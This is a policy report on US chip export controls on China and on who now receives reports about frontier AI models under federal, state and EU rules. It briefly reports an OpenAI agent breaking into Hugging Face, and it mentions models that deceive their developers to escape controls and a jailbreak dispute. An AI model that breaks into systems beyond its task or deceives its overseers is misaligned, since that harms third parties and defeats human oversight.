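In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the president's National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

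BIS did not explain why it included the statement. It may have been giving credit, or making clear that others were responsible for the contents. The second reading fits the administration's long disagreement over how to replace the Diffusion Rule. If the Treasury and the National Security Council took over the drafting, that would help explain why this text was published when earlier drafts were not.

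The statement probably doesn't affect the rule's legal force, since BIS issued the rule as its own regulation and listed its own officials as contacts. But it could affect how well the rule works. BIS staff will have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system, using definitions that another part of the government wrote. Exporters may also wonder whether BIS would defend the rule after the departure of the officials who wanted it.

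### Objections and the next deadlines

Gayed calls the rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, while Moolenaar praises it for tightening controls, but they are describing different parts of it. BIS abolished a national cap and a licence requirement for buyers in countries such as Poland, though neither had ever been applied. It also restricted data centres' rentals to companies such as Tencent, a business it had said for 17 years was outside its regulations.

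Data-centre operators have the strongest complaint, because the rule makes them responsible for knowing who ultimately owns their customers. They must check for both direct and indirect ownership, and the rule also controls indirect access to computing power. In a case like Datasection's, where the contracts ran through a third party, checking the name on the contract would not be enough. Bureaucracy Times points to the cost of complying and doubts whether the government can enforce the rule. If enforcement is weak, the cost will fall mainly on careful operators, because careless ones may skip the checks and never be inspected.

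Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. An operator with several data centres in one region might share some work between them without thinking of them as a unit. If BIS treats them as linked, a few hundred chips used by Chinese customers at each site could together require a licence. The operator could avoid this by keeping those customers on separate systems, though it might then have to leave some chips idle.

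The law firm also calls the rule's claims about whether past deployments were legal "contestable". An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS now says some of those arrangements were already illegal, it will face the same kind of argument it had over its press release on the Diffusion Rule.

Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a 30-day grace period. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. Existing data centres with Chinese customers above the threshold must have obtained a licence by February 17, and applying by then is not enough. BIS will have 29 days after comments close to make any changes before that deadline, while it is also deciding the first applications.

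## Chip controls on China since 2022: in force but repeatedly changed

The bureau that dropped compute reporting and the Diffusion Rule has also controlled exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. President Trump kept those controls, and formally they have proved far more durable than either measure he ended. But his administration has repeatedly changed how much they restrict, often in step with trade talks and sometimes without amending the regulations.

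### Three rounds under Biden

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send China any chip above a performance threshold, or a computer containing one. The requirement also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and later the H800, versions of its best chips with connections to other chips slowed enough to stay under the threshold.

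In October 2023 BIS changed the threshold after learning that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to the roughly 45 countries it still covers. In December 2024 it added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run at full speed. The preamble to the foundry due diligence rule gives this history (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

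Frequent revision does not by itself show that a control is weak. If BIS had left the 2022 threshold alone, the control would have stayed in force while Nvidia designed chips to avoid it. But under Biden, nearly all the revisions tightened the controls.

### The foundry rule that stayed

The foundry due diligence rule of January 16, 2025 came from the same outgoing administration as the Diffusion Rule and had the same legal form. Four months later, BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry rule.

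The foundry rule addresses a weakness in performance-based controls. A factory that makes chips to a customer's design may not know how powerful the finished product will be, because the customer can understate its performance and the contract may forbid the factory to study the design file. BIS had told factories to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order a chip just under the warning level and have another company package it into something more powerful.

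A factory has three main ways to overcome the rule's presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted one:

1. BIS has approved the chip's designer.
2. BIS has approved the company that packages the chip, which can confirm the transistor count.
3. The designer is "authorised", meaning that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and gives the factory information to pass on to BIS.

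The third option was temporary. After April 13, 2026, a designer also needed to have applied for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied unless BIS had approved it by then. For a company that applied on April 13, that deadline was October 10. Delays at BIS would make this rule stricter, whereas they would have weakened the unfinished reporting rule.

BIS does not appear to have explained why it spared the foundry rule, but several reasons are plausible. The rule targeted Chinese evasion and did not rank friendly countries. BIS wrote it partly because companies had asked for clearer instructions. It also applied to a small number of manufacturers and packagers, who had to comply from January 31, 2025. By May they had been following it for more than three months, while most duties under the Diffusion Rule had yet to begin.

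Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule may have weakened the foundry rule's presumption. But BIS has since built on the foundry rule with a November 2026 rule, which narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The H20, restricted by letter

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,400, or 15% of an H100's, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company by letter that it now needed one. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

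In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that the licences would be granted. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales under the licences.

The H20's prospects reversed twice in about three months, and neither reversal appeared in the export regulations because BIS did not publish a rule in April or repeal one in July. Nvidia still needed a licence in September, as it had in May, but the government had changed its mind about granting one.

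This flexibility is useful because a letter can stop sales of a newly worrying chip within days, whereas BIS took 317 days to propose a reporting rule. But the government can set aside a letter as easily as it sends one, and it does not have to explain either decision publicly.

### H200s, case by case

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. Until the announcement, BIS had applied a presumption of denial to applications to export such chips to China.

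BIS put the new policy into a final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, so a later chip designed only for the Chinese market would not qualify.

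An applicant has to meet several further conditions:

- **Volume:** total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **American supply:** the exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check each shipment there, though it may test a sample.
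- **Customer checks:** the buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The application must also list remote users in, or with parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The volume limit scales with American sales, so Nvidia could send China up to 500,000 H200s if it had shipped a million to American users. By contrast, BIS set the Diffusion Rule's national caps in advance as fixed amounts of computing power. A limit tied to sales protects the relative position of American buyers but does not hold Chinese computing power below any particular level.

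The new policy applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if the chips ship from another country or the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for Hangzhou than for Malaysia. Routing chips through the United States makes testing easier. It also helps the government collect its share, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but the government can charge a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan.

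BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of success. The licence requirement remained, but BIS had removed the presumption of denial, which had been the main restriction on this class of chip.

### Six weeks of the affiliates rule

BIS restricts exports to particular companies through its Entity List. Until September 2025 the restrictions applied only to the companies named there, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule, published on September 30, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS added the holdings together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was restricted too.

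BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 41 days after publishing it. Miller & Chevalier attribute the suspension to trade negotiations with China. Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on a truce at the end of October, under which China paused new export controls on rare earths.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included amendments in its suspension notice (Federal Register, 2025) that would automatically restore the rule on November 10, 2026. This is a sensible way to make a suspended control more durable, since the agency has to act again to keep it suspended. But BIS did so easily with a short notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect on November 9 and extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

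The notice gives no reason for the two extra months, but China's matching extensions suggest that they were part of the two countries' trade truce. On the same day, Beijing extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. It did the same for measures against 11 American entities on another list. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), that decision implemented the results of September talks in New York and Washington. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treated the American extension as part of the truce.

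If the rule returns in January, BIS will have suspended it for 14 months after applying it for six weeks. The suspension may only modestly weaken controls on the most advanced chips, because the older headquarters test covers Chinese-owned companies whether or not they are on the list. It matters more for other goods, such as chipmaking equipment.

### Bills to fix the controls in law

Only Congress can stop the executive branch from adjusting the controls in this way. It came close to limiting that discretion a year ago, when the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the 2026 defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators left it out of the final law. BIS then put a similar condition into its H200 rule, but it can remove that condition itself.

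In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to the next defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the chip buyer Megaspeed greatly increased support for these measures in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus" on limiting China's access, and lawmakers were promoting four bills (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

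| Bill | What it would do | Nearest existing control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips | BIS and other agencies decide on licences |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track the location of advanced chips | Checks on customers, but no general duty to track chips |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | American controls on such equipment |
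| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce tools to stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad | The November 2026 rule on rented computing |

On December 3, the day Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says the chairman's approval was the last the sponsors needed. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain. Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to quickly pass the Overwatch measure, which he sponsors and now calls "SI Overwatch". IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips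 and 36% opposed them.

House Republicans published the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on December 8, and it was still a bill on December 9. According to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, Commerce would have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and other countries of concern. For another group of chips, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of shipments to users in the United States.

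The 50% limit closely matches the one BIS adopted in January. Congress would be accepting Trump's relaxation and preventing him from going further, rather than restoring the policy he inherited, under which BIS presumed that it would refuse H200s. BIS could still be stricter than the statute, since a maximum does not oblige it to approve anything.

The ban on better chips may also be short. Faisal reports that it would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, for at least 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in late December and Congress let the ban lapse at the earliest date, it would end around June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office, and so would not bind the next administration. Congress could renew the ban in its annual defence bill, but it would have to keep doing so, as it does with the Defense Production Act.

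### What legal survival was worth

The surviving controls still have some force, and BIS punishes violations with large penalties. In July 2025 the software company Cadence accepted $140 million in penalties and forfeitures over exports to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-largest penalty in the bureau's history, over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment. BIS also received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year and has requested a further increase that would more than double its enforcement team.

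By Miller & Chevalier's count, BIS added 143 entities to the Entity List in 2025, all before the November truce took effect, and none in the first half of 2026. Reuters reported that lawmakers were criticising Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies. The list remained law and BIS could still punish companies that ignored it, but for at least those months BIS did not extend it to new buyers.

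On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control statute to publish licensing data on Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and Commerce had approved 879,868. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that it was unclear how many had reached China.

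Even a lenient licensing system gives Congress something to object to, and it lets the government see who is asking for chips and how many it has approved. Those records are far better information than the single anonymous estimate of sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad during the non-enforcement period.

The same records show that whether a control remains in force is a poor guide to how strict it is. The approvals cover more than 17 times as many chips as the number of H100s the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland under ordinary licences through 2027, although some of the approved chips may be slower than H100s. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. BIS's control on rented computing, with a threshold of about 760 H100s, took effect the day Mast published these figures. The two policies are legally compatible, because BIS can approve one application and refuse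 another, but together they do not set a settled limit on Tencent's computing power.

A future administration could quickly return to refusing licences for H200 exports to China, because the licence requirement, definitions and staff are already in place. It would not have to spend a year writing a rule, but it could not recover chips already delivered. As insurance, a control like this saves most of the time needed to write a replacement, but it does not guarantee any particular level of protection in the meantime. In this case, the level depended partly on what the US government wanted from China at the time.

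## Who receives reports on frontier AI now

Export licences give American officials some idea of who is buying chips abroad, but they don't show what developers plan to train in the United States, which was the purpose of the reports required by the 2023 order. Other arrangements now partly replace those reports. Federal officials test some finished models by agreement with the companies, California collects incident reports and risk summaries, and developers must notify the European Commission of large training runs. But no government seems to collect information on the location and size of computing clusters in the United States.

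### Testing by agreement

The oldest federal arrangement dates from 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not make test results public and left out other frontier companies. In May 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the center also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI action plan.

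Developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This makes the tests more informative because a model that refuses to write malware for ordinary users may still be able to write it. In this respect the agreements go further than the 2023 order, under which companies only reported the results of their own tests. But companies can decline to sign, and the public descriptions of the agreements don't mention reports on future training or computing clusters.

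### Why the administration changed course

Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order because he thought it hindered innovation, and for more than a year his administration mostly left frontier models alone. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Mythos partly inspired a new order on AI safety, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

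Officials disagreed about how far the order should go. The first draft asked companies for 90 days of access to new models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump dropped it in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns about its effect on the industry, NOTUS reported. Trump also feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. On June 2, less than two weeks after dropping the draft and 498 days after revoking Biden's order, he signed a version that asks for up to 30 days.

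### What developers may offer under the June order

The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
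2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order puts the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so officials could have a model for more than a month before the public gets it. Some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, instead put the 30 days before public release.

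The order defines a covered model by its abilities and does not ask companies for their training compute, training plans or cluster locations. Defining models by ability avoids a weakness of training-compute thresholds. A developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less compute, as DeepSeek did with a strong one, could stay below 10^26 FLOP, but its model could still qualify under the NSA's benchmark. The disadvantage is that officials can't measure a model's abilities until the company has at least partly trained it, whereas a company knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts.

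The benchmark also covers only hacking, while Biden's order asked for test results on biological weapons and self-replication as well. A model that deceived its own developers but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

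On June 5 Trump also signed a national security memorandum that directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include information sharing and joint testing. The memorandum is the closest federal successor to the 2023 order's reports on how companies guarded their model weights, but officials will learn only what companies choose to show them. The service also warns that a government store of sensitive model details could attract hackers, a risk that the 2023 reports also carried.

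### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the process in detail. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but described none of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Fortune (2026) reported that companies that met officials the next day agreed to the framework. The White House decided not to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret.

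Most of what is known comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and logs record who does. Several officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

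Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This timing helps officials test what customers will receive, but it does little to warn the government of risks during development, because a company may use a model internally for months before offering it for review. The 30 days are also long enough for a developer with 100,000 H100s to complete another 10^26-operation training run while officials are still examining the previous model.

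Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, since publishing it could help developers train models to pass and show adversaries what the NSA worries about. Hiding which developers the framework covers is harder to justify. One source told Axios that the government's definition of a frontier model came down to "you know what I mean". Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the meetings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Even companies in the meetings have been working largely from memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9.

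The same report found that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that models cause before release. This gap had become a practical problem after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

### Voluntary review or licensing

Events in June made participation look less voluntary. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the controls came three days after the launch of Fable 5 and followed a disagreement over a possible jailbreak (a way to bypass a model's safeguards). On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process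 should become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. He writes that the government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may use them, and that no company can safely refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He fears that a president could secretly favour one political party as a "trusted partner", or hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

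Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Critics on the right also object to the present arrangement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that it seemed likely to become more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

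The administration says it is cooperating with companies. Its order expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, and officials contrast their work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with Biden's top-down approach, according to JURIST. At a White House event in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Just Security makes a legal point in the administration's favour, that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose mandatory licensing because the order relies on no statute that would permit it.

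That is a good answer to the claim that the order itself created a licence, but it doesn't settle what happens in practice. Commerce didn't need the June order to restrict Anthropic's models through export controls, and a company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider that power too. Conner is therefore probably right that the largest companies have little real choice, although his evidence comes from two companies over a few weeks. If he is right, federal officials see most leading closed American models before release and can delay them, which they could not do under Biden's order. They still don't receive the reports on training plans and clusters that Biden's order required.

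### The September accord

On September 29 Trump signed an order that makes "super intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The same day, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate two-page accord on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

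- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is broader than the June order because it covers alignment, biological and chemical threats, and the training period. But the reports go to each company's own directors, not to the government. A board committee may also have limited power at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

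Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text says governments might eventually write its measures into law. A later chief executive could therefore drop the commitment without breaking any law.

### Three state laws

The strongest American reporting duties now come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million count as "large" and have additional duties.

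Much of what companies must disclose goes to the public. Large developers publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and secure the weights of unreleased models. With each new frontier model, they also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of any work by outside evaluators. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or security.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

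These summaries are the closest American successor to the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024. They can reveal a dangerous model before its release, which the federal review may not do. But each company summarises its own assessment, and the office has no equivalent to the 30-day round of detailed questions that BIS planned. As an emergency office, it also needs AI specialists to judge what it receives. California's law lets the office pass incident reports to the federal government.

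SB 53 uses training compute to determine which companies have duties, but it does not make them report their compute, planned training runs or clusters. Because of the law's revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with no products could also train a model above 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework or send the internal-use summaries. Biden's order applied regardless of revenue.

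Axios noted that the state laws did not capture what happened at Hugging Face, and California's definitions help explain why. Stolen weights or loss of control over a model count as a critical safety incident only if someone died or suffered bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's website without hurting anyone could fall outside all of these categories.

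New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state rewrote it to follow California's law closely, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, but companies will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales. That is a weak deterrent, though it is a hundred times the maximum fine for failing to file the reports required by the 2023 order.

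Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If Illinois enforces it, companies will be legally required to do part of what six of them promised in the September accord.

### Attempts to override the states

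Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can override these laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his officials considered onerous. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes the June order as building on the December one.

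The December order did not repeal any state law, and legislators largely ignored the threat. Lawmakers from both parties said they had no plans to stop passing AI laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to bar the administration from spending federal money to carry out the order. Illinois passed SB 315 after Trump signed the order.

In March 2026 the administration used its National Policy Framework (White House, 2026) to ask Congress to replace state laws it considered burdensome with a national standard. Congress does not appear to have passed a law based on the proposal. In June Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had objected two years earlier to collecting AI reports under a defence law, circulated a draft Great American AI Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the Congressional Research Service, the draft outlined rules on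 transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. If it passed, Congress would have voted specifically for federal oversight of these models, which it never did for Biden's reporting requirement.

OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism". Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that Congress would first write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which would then override the states. The order matters for safety because overriding the states without adopting their duties would end most of the compulsory reporting on frontier AI that still exists in the United States. If Congress adopted the duties first, they would apply nationwide and would not depend on three state governments.

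SB 53 already allows part of such a change. California's emergency office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's own incident reports. No such standard exists yet, so companies still have to report to California.

### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the 2023 order's requirement that developers report planned training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American thresholds. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that the model will reach it. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the total before a large training run begins, since they normally plan their computing budgets.

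Even a notice sent at the two-week deadline could arrive in time to be useful. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days. If its owner notified the Commission two weeks later, a run intended to reach 10^26 FLOP would still have about 12 days left. The Commission could then start asking questions, though the notice alone would not give it the power to stop the run.

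Developers of these models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and the hardware they run on, and report serious incidents. They must keep records of training compute and test results and give them to the Commission if it demands them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

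In July 2026, the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The amendment seems to have left the 10^25 threshold and the notification duty unchanged.

The European duty has two limits as a replacement for the American reports. It applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a model kept for internal use. The information also goes to the European Commission, under confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets, so the Commission may know about an American training run before anyone in the American government does.

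### Who receives each item now

"Duty" below means a law requires the company to provide the information, and "choice" means the company may decline. The federal column covers activity in the United States, so it excludes exporters' filings with BIS, which concern chips sent abroad.

| Item in the 2023 order | Federal government | States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training | Choice: developers may discuss models under development | Nobody | Duty: notice that a model for the EU market will pass 10^25 FLOP |
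| Location and size of clusters | Nobody | Nobody | No routine report; records of training compute on request |
| Security of model weights | Choice: cooperation with defence and intelligence agencies | Duty: large developers publish their practices in California, and in New York from 2027 | Duty: companies must secure their models and answer the Commission's questions |
| Test results | Choice: officials test models themselves before release | Duty: published summaries, plus summaries on internal use for California's emergency office | Duty: records of tests on request |

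## Why some measures lasted and others did not

The Trump administration ended compute reporting and the Diffusion Rule, but it kept other measures it had inherited, including the chip controls on China and NIST's agreements to test AI models. The table compares eight measures that governments have ended, suspended or kept.

| Measure | Legal form | Time in force before reversal | Had compliance begun? | Who gained from keeping it | Who paid | Stated purpose | Durability: legal / operational / functional |
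|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reports under the 2023 order | Executive order, one survey, a proposed rule | 448 days | Companies answered the survey; quarterly reports never began | Officials who wanted the information | A few developers and cluster owners | Safe AI; defence planning | No / no / partly, through states, the EU and voluntary tests |
| Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | 118 days from publication to non-enforcement | Barely; most duties were two days away | The largest American cloud companies, to a degree | Chip sellers; buyers in the middle group | Keep America's lead; stop diversion | Until November 2026 / no / partly |
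| Affiliates rule | Interim final rule | 41 days | Yes | Officials policing the Entity List | Exporters; subsidiaries of listed companies | Stop listed companies buying through subsidiaries | Suspended / no / partly |
| Foundry rule | Interim final rule | Not reversed (since January 2025) | Yes | Chip designers and packagers that BIS had approved | A few chip factories; unapproved designers | Stop diversion to China | Yes / yes / in doubt since May 2025 |
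| Chip controls on China | Export rules | Not reversed (since October 2022) | Yes | American competitors of Chinese AI companies | Nvidia, AMD and Chinese buyers | Limit China's military use of AI | Yes / yes / varies with licensing policy |
| Order 13984 on foreign cloud customers | Executive order | Not reversed (since January 2021) | No | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Stop foreign hackers using American clouds | Yes / no / no |
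| NIST testing agreements | Voluntary agreements | Not ended (since 2024) | Yes | Officials; developers seeking goodwill | Developers, in staff time | Find dangerous abilities | No legal duty / yes / yes, for companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Not reversed (since January 2026) | Yes | State officials and the public | Large developers | Disclose catastrophic risks | Yes / yes / partly |

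Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on his last full day in office in January 2021, and Biden never revoked it. But Commerce seems never to have finished the rule needed to carry it out, so the order has stood for almost six years without anyone having to obey it.

### How often presidents revoke earlier orders

New presidents leave most of their predecessors' executive orders in place. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, studied nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial ones. An order had an 11% chance on average of being revoked in the next presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, which makes the base rate after a change of party roughly one in seven.

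The published coefficients allow an estimate that fits the 2023 order more closely. The order consisted mostly of instructions to agencies, Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House, and his successor came from the other party and had majorities in both chambers. In the version of the model without control variables, those features give log-odds of −2.395 + 0.518 + 1.455 − 0.979 = −1.401, or about a 20% probability of revocation. With a successor from Biden's own party, the probability would have been about 13%.

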